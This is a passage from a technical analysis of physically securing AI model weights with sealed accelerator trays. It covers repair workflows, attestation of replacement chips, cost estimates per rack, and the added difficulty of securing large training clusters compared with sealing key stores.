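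Some broken parts go back to the manufacturer, as many did at IBM. A part that has held readable weights or keys should stay on site unless the operator is certain that none remain. Destroying it is safer but rules out a warranty repair.

Faulty trays could be repaired away from the rack. Staff would remove the tray, still sealed, and put in one that another team had already inspected and sealed. They would open the faulty tray later in a guarded workshop with X-ray equipment. The rack would return to service sooner, and inspectors would be under less pressure to hurry because no customers would be waiting for the repair. If 23 trays arrived each day and each repair took four days, the workshop would hold about 90 trays at a time. Trays that fail repeatedly deserve the closest inspection, because an attacker could hide an unauthorized opening among the many made for repairs.

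Discarding failed trays instead of repairing them would avoid most of these risks but cost too much. Dividing the price of a rack by its 18 trays gives about $170,000 per tray, which is somewhat too high because the rack price also includes switches. At the assumed 5% failure rate, discarding 3.6 trays a year would cost about $620,000 per rack, or 16% of what the rack cost to install.

When a repair replaces a chip, the new chip has a new identity, which somebody has to add to the list of chips trusted in attestation. An attacker with the authority to do this could add a chip of their own, so the people who approve new chips should not be the ones who install them.

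### What would it cost?

No public price exists for a sealed rack of accelerators. *Technical Options* gives a rough guess, in percentages, of the extra cost developers would tolerate for its enforcement hardware. The table applies those percentages to Patel and Nishball's figure of $3.9 million per rack.

| Circumstances | Tolerable increase | Per rack | For 1,400 racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 1 to 2% | $39,000 to $78,000 | $55 million to $109 million |
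| Needed to satisfy regulations | 5% | $195,000 | $273 million |
| High-level support | 20% | $780,000 | $1.1 billion |

Repair staff would use up some of this. If each opening takes three people four hours, 23 openings a day need about 48 full-time employees. At $200,000 each per year, they would cost $38 million over four years, or 0.7% of the price of the racks. Keeping 90 trays in the workshop would add nearly 0.4%.

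Encryption may cost more. Without dedicated circuits, encrypting the traffic between GPUs would add about 3% and bring the total to about 4%, which is more than developers would tolerate in typical circumstances. The 5% limit would then leave less than $40,000 per rack for the enclosures and sensors, compared with about $150,000 with dedicated encryption circuits.

These estimates suggest that a 5% limit might be realistic for sealed trays if the encryption is efficient and the enclosures are cheap. A sealed rack with eight spare GPUs would need a limit closer to 20%. Neither estimate includes the cost of developing the enclosure or of slower cooling.

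### Small sites, large clusters and key stores

A secured site with ten racks would have about 59 openings and one false trip a year. With one opening every six days, a small team could get to know the hardware well and inspect every tray carefully. Serving also tolerates failures well. At six GPUs per copy, a rack could hold up to 12 copies of a one-terabyte model. Losing a tray would interrupt one or two of them while the others kept answering requests.

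Large training runs tolerate failures much less well because all the GPUs normally work in step. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if each network link lasted five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first job failure within half an hour. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that with a failure every 18 minutes and a 10-minute recovery, the cluster would spend only 44% of its time training. They raised this to 80% by letting most of the cluster keep training while the group containing the failed GPU recovered.

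That improvement depends on the recovering GPUs copying the current model directly from other GPUs within tens of seconds. This leaves no time for a person to approve the transfer, so an automatic attestation check would have to control whether a newly repaired tray receives the weights. A thief with a stolen attestation key might pass that check.

Training also moves weights far more than serving does. Lablup's cluster saved its progress to shared storage about every two and a half hours, so encrypted copies of the weights would regularly leave the sealed trays. According to Salpekar and colleagues, a cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs inevitably spans several buildings, so a training run of that size would break the SL5 draft's single-building rule even if every tray were perfectly sealed.

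Sealing only the key stores is far easier. A fleet of 1,400 racks might need 20 hardware security modules (HSMs). If each had one false trip per decade, the fleet would have two a year, and another HSM could take over each time. Operators can buy certified modules today, and they could service a broken accelerator without opening an HSM. But weights in running accelerators would remain exposed.

It is probably most practical to seal the key stores everywhere first and rely on guarded rooms for large training clusters. Operators could then introduce sealed trays at small serving sites, where mistakes would do less harm, and measure the false-alarm and repair rates there. A ten-rack site would need to run for about three years without a false alarm to show that its false-alarm rate was below one per rack per decade.
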